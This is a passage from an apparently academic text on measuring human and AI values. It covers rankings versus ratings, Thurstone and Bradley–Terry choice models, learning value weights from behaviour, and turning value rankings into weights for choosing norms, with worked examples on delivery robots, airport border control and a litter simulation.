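Suppose a designer arranges seven values in seven sets of three, so that each value appears three times and every pair of values meets exactly once. Someone who answers consistently will give her top value a score of 3, the next a score of 2, and so on down to −3. She gets these evenly spaced scores whether her top value matters far more to her than the others or only slightly more, because the even spacing comes from the design and her answers reveal only her ranking. The scores become uneven only if she contradicts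 herself. People do contradict themselves in practice, and researchers use the pattern of contradictions to estimate distances between values.

### What happens when the same survey ranks and rates

*The Measurement of Values for Children* reviews work from the 1970s that compared rankings and ratings of the values on Rokeach's lists. The two formats gave much the same average order for a sample, but the orders they gave for individuals matched much less well, mainly because ratings allow ties. Rankings were slightly more stable when people answered again later, while ratings predicted other things about people somewhat better. One analysis needed three times as many underlying factors to account for ratings as for rankings of the same values.

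The 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included an experiment that drew on these studies. It used the sociologist Melvin Kohn's list of 13 qualities that parents might want in a child, including good manners, honesty, obedience and an interest in how and why things happen. The survey organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. In two versions, respondents had to pick the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. These versions differed only in whether the list referred to "he" or "a child". In the third, respondents had to rate each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

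Both formats use scores from 1 to 5, so the two data files look alike. In the ranking versions, the top quality scores 5, the other two favourites score 4, the seven unmentioned qualities score 3, the next two score 2 and the bottom one scores 1. These scores always add up to 39, so every parent's average is 3. In the rating version, a parent can give 5 to everything. A 5 therefore means "chosen above twelve others" in one data set and "extremely important" in the other.

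Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the formats on data from this survey. They judged that the formats ordered the qualities similarly for the sample as a whole but differed in the structure of individual differences they showed. This is partly because ratings all correlate positively if some people rate nearly everything high and others do not, whereas the fixed sum of rankings pushes their correlations towards negative values. In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin examined this discrepancy again, using 466 adults from the same survey. The hypothesis is that associations between values, and between values and other variables, should stay the same whatever the format. The evidence on parental values had cast doubt on it.

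Researchers disagree about whether to use rankings or ratings. Ranking is harder, and by one estimate takes three times as long. The extra effort may be worthwhile, because people who can rate every item highly have little reason to make difficult choices. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, favoured ratings and claimed evidence for their "superior validity". This kind of validity is about whether scores relate to other things as they should. Ratings can do well on it simply because they keep the ties and the overall level that a ranking discards, which is a real advantage.

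How much the format matters for an alignment score depends on the first step of the calculation. A designer who needs only a community's order of values can probably use either format, but one who wants Ana's own value system should expect it to change with the format.

### The same questions in different countries

Comparing countries adds another problem, since a question may work differently in Finland and in Portugal. Psychologists test for this with a model in which a person's answer to an item equals

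intercept + loading × importance of the value + error.

The loading is how many points the answer rises when the underlying importance rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer that someone with zero underlying importance would give. Researchers test three conditions in turn. Configural invariance holds if the same items belong to the same values in every country. Metric invariance holds if the loadings are also equal, and scalar invariance holds if the intercepts are equal too. Equal loadings mean that countries share a unit and equal intercepts mean that they share a zero, which are the two free choices on an interval scale.

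Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, ran these tests on the European Social Survey's 21 portraits in 20 countries. They could separate seven values rather than Schwartz's ten, because some neighbouring values were too close to distinguish. Loadings were equal enough across the countries, but intercepts were not equal in all of them. Researchers can therefore compare how strongly a value is associated with attitudes to immigration, for example, in two countries, but they cannot conclude from a higher national mean that one country cares more about security.

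Centring removes a tendency to give high answers to every question, but not a shift that affects one item, such as a translation that makes obedience sound servile. The test is also limited because the model treats the six answers as equally spaced. Passing it shows that two countries use the scale in the same way, but not that the scale's steps are even.

### Numbers from inconsistent choices

Rankings and ratings rely on self-reports. Observed choices are another source, and they seem to give real distances between values, because people waver between close options but seldom between distant ones. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, turned this idea into a model in 1927.

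Thurstone supposed that the importance a person attaches to an item varies a little from moment to moment. On each occasion she experiences a value drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and she chooses whichever item feels more important at that moment. If all items have the same σ and vary independently, the probability that she chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / (σ√2)),

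where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952 that is easier to calculate with:

P(a over b) = exp(uₐ) / (exp(uₐ) + exp(u_b)).

The odds of choosing a over b then depend only on the difference uₐ − u_b. A difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability of choosing a.

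Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, insisted that such numbers count as measurements only if they pass a test. For every pair of items, the distance on the scale must match the separation found by comparing the two directly, within measurement error. Suppose Carla chooses safety over fairness 90% of the time and fairness over speed 90% of the time. Thurstone's model then predicts that she will choose safety over speed 99.5% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 98.8%. If she does so only 92% of the time, both models are wrong about her, the distances mean little, and her choices refute the claim that the numbers form an interval scale.

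The unit is another matter. In Thurstone's formula, doubling every μ and also doubling σ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of choice data can reveal both. Researchers fix σ by convention. The Bradley–Terry model hides the same convention, which becomes visible if we write it with an explicit consistency parameter β:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uₐ − u_b))).

The data determine only the product of β and the differences in u, and the standard model sets β to 1.

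Suppose Carla and her colleague Dan give the three values the same importance: safety 3, fairness 2 and speed 1. Carla chooses carefully, with β = 3, and Dan chooses in a hurry, with β = 0.5. Carla will choose safety over fairness 95% of the time, and Dan will do so 62% of the time. A researcher who fits the standard model to many such choices, with speed set at 0, gets 6, 3 and 0 for Carla and 1, 0.5 and 0 for Dan. Carla appears to care six times as much as Dan about the difference between safety and speed, although they care about it equally. Their choices would have looked the same if both were equally careful and Carla's priorities were six times stronger.

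For both people, safety still lies as far above fairness as fairness lies above speed, whatever the value of β. The fitted numbers for one person therefore support interval-scale statements, as long as she is equally consistent on every pair. That assumption can easily fail. If the company has drilled Carla in safety rules, for example, she may answer every question about safety without hesitating, and her fluency will show up in the model as a wide gap in importance.

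If Carla always chooses safety over fairness, the probability of that choice is 100%, which no finite difference between the two importance numbers can produce. The fitting procedure keeps pushing the numbers apart until the researcher or a built-in limit stops it. All the information about distance comes from people's mistakes and changes of mind, so the choices of someone who makes none give only an order.

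### Learning value systems from behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use these models to learn importance weights for software agents in two stages. An algorithm first learns the grounding function from comparisons of which course of action serves a given value better. It then uses what an agent does or prefers overall to learn the weights the agent gives to the values.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat a value system as a ranking of outcomes, so in their 2026 paper on individual agents they require only that the learned function rank courses of action as the agent would. A good result is therefore evidence about how the agent orders outcomes, but not necessarily about the weights.

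The first stage, however, requires more than an ordering. For each pair of courses of action, the training data include a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one serves the value, computed with the Bradley–Terry formula. Here the number expresses a degree of preference and involves no randomness. The paper proves that, if training succeeds and chains of comparisons connect all the examples, the learned alignment numbers differ from the original ones only by an added constant. The unit is preserved because the training data already contained it. The paper also shows that the learned numbers rank outcomes correctly under any set of weights if each value's numbers have been shifted by their own constant and all have been stretched by one common factor. If an error stretched one value more than another, the same weights would produce a different ranking.

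Human experts are unlikely to supply such exact degrees, so the paper suggests asking people to rate each course of action from 1 to some maximum and putting the ratings into the formula. This brings back the problems of rating scales. An expert who rates two routes 2 and 4 on a five-point scale implies a degree of 0.88. If she expresses the same opinion as 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale, the degree becomes 0.98 and the learned gap doubles. This does no harm if every value is rated on the same scale and people use the scale in the same way for each value, but both conditions need to be checked.

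In one simulation of the second stage, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which favours good practice, and proximity, which favours saving lives above all else. The researchers simulated six agents with different weights, and the algorithm recovered every weight to within about 0.002. The functions it learned agreed with the agents' preferences on more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of courses of action.

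The other simulation uses a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai. Drivers choose routes according to sustainability (fuel consumption), comfort and efficiency (travel time). The algorithm reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, except where routes were equally good, but it did not always find the weights the drivers had used.

| Driver's weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ordered correctly |
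|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row gives sustainability no weight, yet the algorithm estimates his weight on it at about 15%. According to the paper, roads with faster traffic also use less fuel, so weight on efficiency can lead to the same choices as weight on sustainability. When a choice serves both values, an observer cannot tell from that choice which one motivated it.

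The two simulations also differ in how choices are made, which probably matters too. The simulated firefighters choose with some randomness, and the learning algorithm assumes exactly the kind of randomness the researchers built into them, so the firefighter result is a best case. The drivers always take the best route by their own weights, so their choices only narrow the weights down to a range. If a real firefighter were twice as erratic as the simulated ones, the fitted weights would come out half as large. Dividing them by their sum would recover the relative weights, but only if the assumed pattern of randomness were right.

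### Real travellers and whole societies

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to real people. Each of 388 Swiss train travellers had chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. From these attributes the researchers defined three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. They put no constraint on the model's comfort ranking in the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had a shorter interval.

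When the algorithm fitted one value system to everyone, it gave comfort practically all the weight (0.99) and predicted 80.7% of each traveller's choices on average. This doesn't mean that Swiss travellers don't care about time or money. The authors suspect that the result arose from cases in which the algorithm was free to define comfort in whatever way improved the fit. The weight therefore partly reflected how the algorithm had defined comfort.

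Their supplement uses three outcomes to show why the grounding and the weights are so entangled. An agent ranks the outcomes first, third, second on one value; second, third, first on the other; and first, second, third overall. Satisfaction scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) fit the rankings on both values, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the overall order. Changing the third outcome's scores to (0.3, 0.7) fits both rankings equally well, but then no weights reproduce the overall order. The first outcome can beat the second only if the first value has more weight, and the second outcome can beat the third only if the second value does.

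The authors conclude that the algorithm should learn the grounding and the weights together, so that it chooses satisfaction numbers for which suitable weights exist. This improved prediction. When they fixed the grounding first, a single value system predicted 75.0% of choices. But learning the two together means that the spacing of the satisfaction numbers depends partly on the requirement that a weighted sum fit the choices. A successful fit therefore supports the weighted sum less than it would if the spacing had come from elsewhere.

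Splitting the travellers into three groups gave more believable results. About 262 people were in a group with a weight of 0.92 on comfort, 88 in one with 0.70 on time, and 38 in one with 0.89 on cost. The share of choices predicted correctly rose to 84.5%. The time group had more than twice the average share of business travellers, and the cost group had nearly twice the average share of shoppers, although the algorithm had not used this information. This is good evidence that the groups have different priorities, and that conclusion would hold under many other sets of weights. A model that didn't include values predicted about 96% of choices, so the three weights missed much of what influenced these travellers.

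For sequences of actions, the 2026 paper on societies returns to simulations, where Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use plain answers (better, worse or equal) instead of degrees of preference. The spread of the learned rewards must therefore come from something other than the answers. In the firefighter simulation, the network's output can only range from −1 to 1. In the other, where a car has to reach its destination while respecting safety and comfort, the researchers cut the learned rewards off at −100 and 100 to avoid numerical overflow. These engineering choices help to settle the unit, which perfectly consistent answers would not do. The method reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences between courses of action and 90.8% of the cars'. The algorithm sorted the cars' 14 different value systems into four to six groups, so quite different weights can evidently lead to much the same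 choices.

### Utilities for language models

Researchers now apply the same statistical models to language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. They report that larger models have more coherent preferences, meaning that a single set of utilities predicts those preferences better. They also computed exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives differently by country.

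The convention about noise is especially easy to see in language models, because researchers can adjust the noise through temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a model must choose between outcomes A and B and picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1, it will pick A 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. The fitted gap between the two outcomes doubles from 1 to 2, though nothing inside the model has changed. A larger gap in one model than in another can therefore reflect different settings or greater consistency instead of a stronger preference.

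The exchange rates are more reliable than the sizes of the utilities. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two outcomes, their utilities are equal whatever the temperature or unit. The weakness is in how researchers find this point of indifference. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each good, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, and calculate the exchange rate from the curves. Researchers could test that rate by offering the model the predicted trade directly. They would also have to rule out false indifference, because a model that always picks the option listed first will look exactly indifferent once they swap the order of the options and average the results.

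Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, rank a model's values by Elo rating, a system devised for chess. They pose dilemmas in which each action serves certain values, and a value wins when the model chooses the action that serves it. In Elo's formula a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so it is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. The ratings can support a ranking of one model's values and, if they pass Thurstone's test, comparisons of the gaps between those values. Ratings of 1,200 for truthfulness and 1,000 for privacy do not show that truthfulness matters 20% more, because the starting level of the ratings is a convention.

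These ratings also mix a value's importance with how well an action satisfies it. A model may choose the action that protects privacy because it gives privacy priority, or because the other action would have done very little for its own value. This difference may average out over many varied dilemmas, but a value that often appears in lopsided ones will be rated too high or too low. Separating importance from satisfaction would require data on how much each action does for each value, which is the grounding that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn.

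## Ranked values: what an order decides, and what happens when it is turned into weights

Most procedures for collecting importance data yield a reliable order of values but not reliable distances between them. Some decisions about norms need only the order. For the others, a designer has to leave the question open, ask people for more information, or assume numbers that people didn't provide.

### Deciding on the top value first

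The simplest way to decide with a ranking is lexicographic choice. One picks the option that does best on the most important value and looks at the next value only to break a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Carla ranks safety above fairness and fairness above speed. Suppose she has to choose between two speed limits for her delivery robots. The low limit results in two near misses a month and 40-minute deliveries. The high limit results in three near misses a month and 20-minute deliveries. Under lexicographic choice, she picks the low limit because it is safer, and she would still pick it if its deliveries took four hours.

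This method requires only knowing, for each value, which option does better or whether they tie, so satisfaction can be ordinal. Recoding near misses and minutes separately, with any functions that preserve the order within each, does not change the choice, so nobody has to compare a near miss with a minute.

But the method assumes that Carla would accept any loss of speed for the smallest gain in safety. Her ranking doesn't imply this, and her answers about trade-offs show that it's false. She was indifferent between 30-minute deliveries with two near misses and 20-minute deliveries with three, so she must prefer the high limit to 40-minute deliveries with two near misses. Lexicographic choice therefore misrepresents her preferences, although it is consistent with her ranking. It suits people who give one value absolute priority, and a ranking doesn't show whether someone does.

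Precise measurement makes the problem worse. If researchers estimate near misses to two decimal places, two rules will hardly ever tie on safety, so fairness and speed will rarely affect the choice. Ignoring small differences can help, but it can also make preferences circular. Suppose three speed limits lead to 1, 2 and 3 near misses, with delivery times of 40, 30 and 20 minutes, and Carla ignores a difference of one near miss. She prefers the middle limit to the low one and the high limit to the middle one, both for speed, but she prefers the low limit to the high one for safety, because a difference of two near misses is too large to ignore. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people do choose in circles like this. Sorting the options into fixed bands, such as "at most two near misses" and "more than two", removes the circle, but the choice then depends on where someone drew the line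 between bands.

### Defeat between arguments

Value-based argumentation also treats a higher-ranked value as decisive, but applies the ranking only when one argument attacks another. An attack fails only if the attacked argument promotes the higher-ranked value, so an attack between two arguments that promote the same value always succeeds.

In the diesel debate that Lisowski and colleagues describe, the argument for a ban appeals to environmental responsibility. One objection, that artisans cannot afford new cars, appeals to social fairness. This objection defeats the argument for the first expert, who ranks social fairness above environmental responsibility, but not for the second, who ranks them the other way round. Another claim in the debate, that the city cannot afford any additional costs, appeals to economic viability. The reply that health matters more than the economy counts as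 an appeal to environmental responsibility, and it fails for both experts because both rank economic viability first.

Each attack requires a single comparison between two values, so a debate may never use large parts of a ranking, and different rankings can produce the same successful attacks. Lisowski and colleagues work out when only one ranking fits. In other cases, an observer who knows which attacks an expert accepts still cannot recover her ranking, so we can't always learn people's priorities from the arguments that convince them.

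Recoding does not affect the defeat rule, since the rule uses no numbers, but the rule also does not take into account how much is at stake. For the second expert, an objection from social fairness fails whether the ban would ruin a thousand artisans or inconvenience one, and ten such objections together also fail. That may be acceptable in a debate, where people can answer a weak argument in other ways, but it is harder to accept when the aim is to choose rules.

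### Choosing norms from a ranking alone

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) presents a method for choosing sets of norms without numerical input. The decision maker ranks the values, with ties allowed, and states whether or not each norm promotes each value, with no degrees of promotion.

Their example is border control at an airport, with seven candidate norms and two values, free movement and safety. Only the norm that lets everyone cross freely promotes free movement. The other six promote safety. Four of these apply to everyone and require, respectively, an identity card, a passport, a security check and a customs form. The fifth requires the form only from foreigners, and the sixth only from locals. Free crossing is incompatible with all the other norms. The identity card and the passport are substitutes,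 so one of them is enough. Requiring the form from everyone makes the two narrower form rules redundant, and enacting both narrower rules is also ruled out. They call a set of norms sound if it contains no such conflict or redundancy.

The method turns the ranking of values into a ranking of sets of norms in three steps.

1. Each value stands for the set of norms that promote it, and these sets inherit the order of the values. If free movement comes first, the set containing only free crossing ranks above the set of six safety norms.
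2. The method ranks single norms by counting how often each appears in the sets at the top level, then at the next level, and so on, and comparing these counts lexicographically. Free crossing comes first and the six safety norms tie behind it. This rule, called lex-cel, comes from earlier work in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.
3. It then ranks whole sets of norms in the same manner, by how many top-ranked norms each contains, then by how many from the next class. Free crossing alone has the counts (1, 0). The set of identity card, security check and customs form for everyone has (0, 3). Since 1 is more than 0 in the first place, free crossing wins.

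If safety comes first, the three-norm set wins instead. If the values tie, all seven norms fall into one class, and the three-norm set wins again because it is larger.

Most of this uses only order, but counting the norms within a class treats each norm as an equal contribution. When safety comes first, the paper names two best sets of norms. Both include the security check and the form for everyone, and one adds the identity card while the other adds the passport. Under the paper's counting rule, four more sets tie with these two, because a form that only foreigners or only locals must fill in counts as much as a form for everyone. Splitting the security check into one norm for bags and one for passengers would raise the count without changing anything at the airport.

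The paper defends counting by assuming that all the candidate norms are beneficial, so adding one never makes a set worse. This justifies ranking a set above any smaller set it contains. But the counting rule also ranks two safety norms above a third on its own, which the assumption doesn't justify.

Even this method uses numbers, because the software that searches for the best set of norms works by adding numbers. With free movement ranked first, each safety norm gets 1 and free crossing gets 7, which is one more than the total of everything below it. The paper proves that numbers built this way always order sets of norms exactly as the lexicographic comparison does. The numbers encode only the order, so 70 would work as well as 7.

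### Three lesser norms against one

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) instead scores a norm by adding up the utilities of the values it promotes, each multiplied by how strongly the norm promotes that value. The 2020 paper applies a simplified version of this method to the airport example. Free movement gets a utility of 2 and safety gets 1, so free crossing scores 2 and three compatible safety norms together score 3. The safety norms are chosen, even though the society in the example ranks free movement first.

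Serramia and colleagues call this a violation of the society's preferences and blame the "ad-hoc nature" of the utility formula. The formula is ad hoc, but the result doesn't contradict the society's ranking. A society that ranks free movement above safety hasn't said whether one norm for free movement is worth more than three for safety, and some societies with that ranking would prefer the three safety norms. Choosing a utility of 2 settled that comparison, though nobody had asked the society about it. A utility of 4 would have given the opposite result and fits the ranking equally well.

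A decision maker may also find it hard to say numerically how a norm relates to a value, as Serramia Amoros (2021) observes in *Value-aligned norm selection*, a doctoral thesis from the same line of work. The thesis therefore extends the 2020 qualitative method, which covered only promotion, to labels for several degrees of promotion and demotion, without requiring anyone to say how far apart the degrees are. The researchers have also kept their quantitative method, and *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, presents both.

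### When the order is enough for a weighted sum

Researchers sometimes have satisfaction numbers in a common unit for all values but know only the order of the importance weights. Infinitely many sets of weights fit that order. One option may still score higher than another under all of them, and an exact test can show whether it does.

List the values from the most important down, and write dᵢ for option A's satisfaction on value i minus option B's. With weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ ≥ 0, A's lead over B is

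w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ.

Now take running sums of the differences: D₁ = d₁, D₂ = d₁ + d₂, and so on down the list. The same lead can be written as

(w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + wₘDₘ.

The weights never increase down the list, so no bracket is negative. If no running sum is negative either, A scores at least as high as B under every compatible set of weights. If the running sum over the top k values is negative, B scores higher under weights that are almost equal for those k values and almost zero for the rest.

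Suppose Carla's option A leads B by 0.3 on safety but trails by 0.2 on fairness and by 0.1 on speed. The running sums are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so A never loses under any weights that follow the ranking, although it is worse on two values out of three. If A instead leads by 0.2 on safety, trails by 0.3 on fairness and leads by 0.4 on speed, the sums are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Equal weights and lexicographic choice both favour A, but weights of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 favour B, so the order alone does not settle this comparison.

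One more answer from Carla could settle it, without her having to state exact weights. If she says that a unit of safety is worth at least twice as much to her as a unit of fairness, we only need to check three extreme cases, with weights in the proportions 1:0:0, 2:1:0 and 2:1:1. Every other set of weights that fits her answers is a mixture of these. A leads in all three, by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so A wins.

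The test also shows that the council in the litter example needed only Ana's and Ben's rankings of the two values, not their exact weights for cleanliness (0.7 and 0.4), to tell which rule each preferred. After averaging the two futures, the sweeping duty scores 0.3 higher than the fine on cleanliness and 0.3 lower on free time. Ana ranks cleanliness first, so her running sums are 0.3 and 0, and the fine can never beat the sweeping duty for her. Ben ranks free time first, so the sweeping duty can never beat the fine for him.

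Both verdicts depend on the common unit. Doubling the free-time figures changes Ana's running sums to 0.3 and −0.3, and her ranking no longer decides. The zero points of the satisfaction scales don't matter, because the test uses only differences. The test therefore needs interval scales for satisfaction, with units comparable across values, but only an order for the weights.

An order settles a surprising number of comparisons when every satisfaction number is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. A standard result about random walks gives the chance that one of two options passes the test against the other.

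| Number of values | Chance that the order settles a comparison | Chance that one option is better on every value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 49% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column shows what someone could conclude without any information about importance. Real norms are likely to do worse than random ones, because a norm that serves one value often works against another. If norms always affect two values in opposite ways, the first figure in the middle column falls from 75% to 50%.

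### Rules that turn ranks into weights

A designer who wants a verdict on every comparison has to choose particular weights. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that people may find a partial order (one that leaves some pairs of values uncompared) more natural to give than numbers, and remark that such orders "can easily be translated into numeric values". It is easy to find some numbers that fit a ranking, but hard to choose among the many that do.

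Several rules pick one set of weights from the many that fit a given order. *Ethics in norm decision making* (Serramia, 2018) gives each value a utility of one plus the sum of the utilities of all the values below it. For four values without ties, this gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the bottom up. Decision analysts have long used the rank-sum rule, which gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.

They also use the rank-order-centroid rule, which is related to the cumulative test. The most extreme weights that fit a ranking put all the weight on the top value, or split it equally among the top two, the top three, and so on. The rule averages these extremes. With four values, the top value's weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52.

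| Rule | Shares of total weight for four values | Top value's share with ten values |
|---|---|---|
| One plus all lower utilities | 53%, 27%, 13%, 7% | 50% |
| Rank-sum | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 18% |
| Rank-order centroid | 52%, 27%, 15%, 6% | 29% |

Two of the rules give nearly the same weights when there are four values. With ten values, the top value's share ranges from 18% to 50% depending on the rule, even though the ranking is the same.

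The same research group published a different formula for partial orders in 2018. Serramia and colleagues calculate a value's utility by adding up the utilities of only the values immediately below it, plus a random number between 0 and 1. If every random number were 1, a strict ranking of four values would get utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, as under the rank-sum rule, instead of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The method uses random numbers to avoid ties between sets of values. When the decision maker says that two values are equally important, the method ranks one of them higher at random. When she can't compare two values, the paper acknowledges that chance decides which gets the larger utility. Two runs on the same answers can therefore recommend different norms. Serramia Amoros later required a complete ranking, with ties allowed, because partial orders would force the method to make arbitrary assumptions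 about unrelated values. The decision maker then has to compare all the values, but at least a person makes the comparisons.

Converting an order into numbers from −1 to 1, the range Osman and d'Inverno use, raises another problem, because zero means indifference on that scale and negative numbers mean opposition. They report that three doctors at a hospital agreed to rank justice first, then avoiding harm, then patients' autonomy, then beneficence, which covers preventing harm and providing benefits. Spacing the four values evenly over the range would give 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. These numbers would mean that the doctors oppose helping their patients, and an alignment score would reward a hospital for failing to help them. Common knowledge about doctors rules these numbers out, but the ranking does not contain that knowledge.

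### Ties and the top value

With a strict ranking, setting each value's utility to one plus the sum of all lower utilities is attractive because the top value always outweighs all the others together, by exactly one. With utilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a norm that fully promotes only the top value scores 8, while a norm that fully promotes only the other three scores 7.

A later version of the formula, from the same group, allows ties. It sorts the values into classes of equal rank and gives every value in a class a number, called its relevance, equal to one plus the relevances of all lower classes. As printed, the formula counts each class once, however many values it contains. Suppose privacy ranks first, and punctuality, tidiness and quiet tie below it. Each of the three lower values has relevance 1, and privacy has relevance 1 + 1 = 2. A norm that fully promotes the three lower values therefore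 scores 3, higher than the 2 scored by a norm that fully promotes only privacy.

Adding up the relevances of the values instead of the classes would restore the property, since privacy would then get 4, but only for a single norm and full promotion. Two norms that each promoted all three lesser values would score 6, and a norm that half promoted privacy would score 2, less than the 3 for one norm that promoted all the lesser values. A designer who wants the top value to have absolute priority should use lexicographic choice, which always provides it. Without that aim, there is no reason to prefer this formula to the others.

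### Civility against timeliness

The group's example shows how a relevance can decide between norms. Software agents walk from one point to another in a simulated street and sometimes find litter in the way, which they can kick aside or carry to a bin. Of the two values, civility ranks above timeliness. The designer considers three norms but can enact only one, because they conflict or overlap.

The satisfaction numbers come from judgements about actions. According to Serramia Amoros, each action has two numbers for each value, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform and one for how praiseworthy it is to skip. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference. For civility, binning litter in one's path scores 0.8, and leaving it scores 0 because the agent didn't drop it, so an obligation to bin it scores 0.4. A permission scores a fraction of what the obligation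 would, and the decision maker chooses that fraction, which is 1 in this example.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score with relevances 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path duty: agents must bin litter that blocks their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Full duty: agents must bin all the litter they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Kicking permission: agents may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The relevance formula gives timeliness a relevance of 1 and civility a relevance of 2, and the path duty scores highest. But the ranking requires only that civility's relevance be higher than timeliness's. If we keep timeliness at 1 and call civility's relevance r, any r above 1 fits the ranking. The scores are then 0.4r − 0.5 for the path duty, 0.5r − 1 for the full duty and 1 − r for the kicking permission.

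The path duty overtakes the kicking permission when 0.4r − 0.5 = 1 − r, at r = 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07. The full duty overtakes the path duty when 0.1r = 0.5, at r = 5.

| Relevance of civility | Path duty | Full duty | Kicking permission | Winning norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.08 | −0.475 | −0.05 | Kicking permission |
| 1.2 | −0.02 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Path duty |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | Path duty |
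| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −2 | Path duty |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −6 | Full duty |

Each of the three norms is best under some weights that fit the ranking, including the norm that is worst for the higher value. The cumulative test gives the same result without trying any weights. Between the path duty and the kicking permission, for example, the differences are 1.4 on civility and −1.5 on timeliness, so the running sums are 1.4 and −0.1. Their signs differ, so the ranking doesn't settle that pair, though it comes very close. It doesn't settle the other two pairs either. Lexicographic choice would pick the full duty, which does best on civility and would have the agents spend their day collecting litter.

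In the top two rows, every norm scores below zero. The researchers' optimisation also allows the designer to enact nothing, which scores 0. The path duty scores 0.4r − 0.5, where r is civility's relevance, so enacting nothing wins whenever r is below 1.25, and the kicking permission never wins. For part of the range, the answer depends on whether leaving the matter unregulated is one of the town's options.

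The satisfaction numbers are conventions too. Serramia Amoros proposes another promotion rule for supererogatory actions, which are good to do but harmless to skip, arguing that nobody should force people to do them. Under that rule, an obligation scores 0 on a value if skipping the action is neutral for that value. Not picking up litter is neutral for civility, so both cleaning duties lose their civility scores but keep their penalties for the time they take. All three norms then score below zero for every relevance above 1, so enacting none of them scores best.

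### What a convention can do

The researchers acknowledge that no relevance function is universal. They require only that equally ranked values get equal relevance and that higher-ranked values get more. Their formula is one example that meets these conditions, and in the civility game any other r above 1 also meets them.

There is still a case for using a fixed rule. A town that has to decide soon may have only a ranking, and a stated rule lets anyone check and repeat the calculation. If the designer fixes the rule before seeing the options, she can't pick whichever relevance favours the norm she already likes. All three rules in the table of shares would also choose the path duty in the civility game, since two of them give civility a relevance of 2 and the rank-order centroid gives it 3. Simulations by decision analysts provide some support as well, because the rank-order centroid tended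 to choose the same option as the "true" weights more often than the rank-sum rule did. However, the simulations drew the true weights evenly from all the weights that fit a ranking, and the rank-order centroid is the average of those weights. The result was therefore partly built in, and it is little evidence about the weights that people actually have.

With a fixed rule, adding a value that is irrelevant to the choice can also change which norm wins. Suppose the designer adds a third value, quiet, and ranks it between civility and timeliness. None of the three norms affects quiet, so it adds nothing to any score. But the rank-order centroid now gives civility 11/18 of the weight and timeliness 2/18, which raises their ratio from 3 to 5.5. Since that is above 5, the full duty wins. Under the rule of one plus all lower relevances, the ratio rises only from 2 to 4, so the path duty stays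 ahead. Adding two such values raises the ratio to 8, and the full duty wins. A designer could thus get a different norm by adding values to the list, even if no one changed their mind about civility or timeliness.

For this reason, a convention is safest when the designer reports the range over which its answer holds. In the civility game, the path duty is best whenever civility's relevance lies between 1.25 and 5. A range is much easier to check with people than an exact number. The designer could ask them whether they would give up 1.25 points of timeliness to gain one point of civility, and whether they would give up five. If they say yes to the first and no to the second, the path duty wins and she needs no formula.

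## Weighted sums across values

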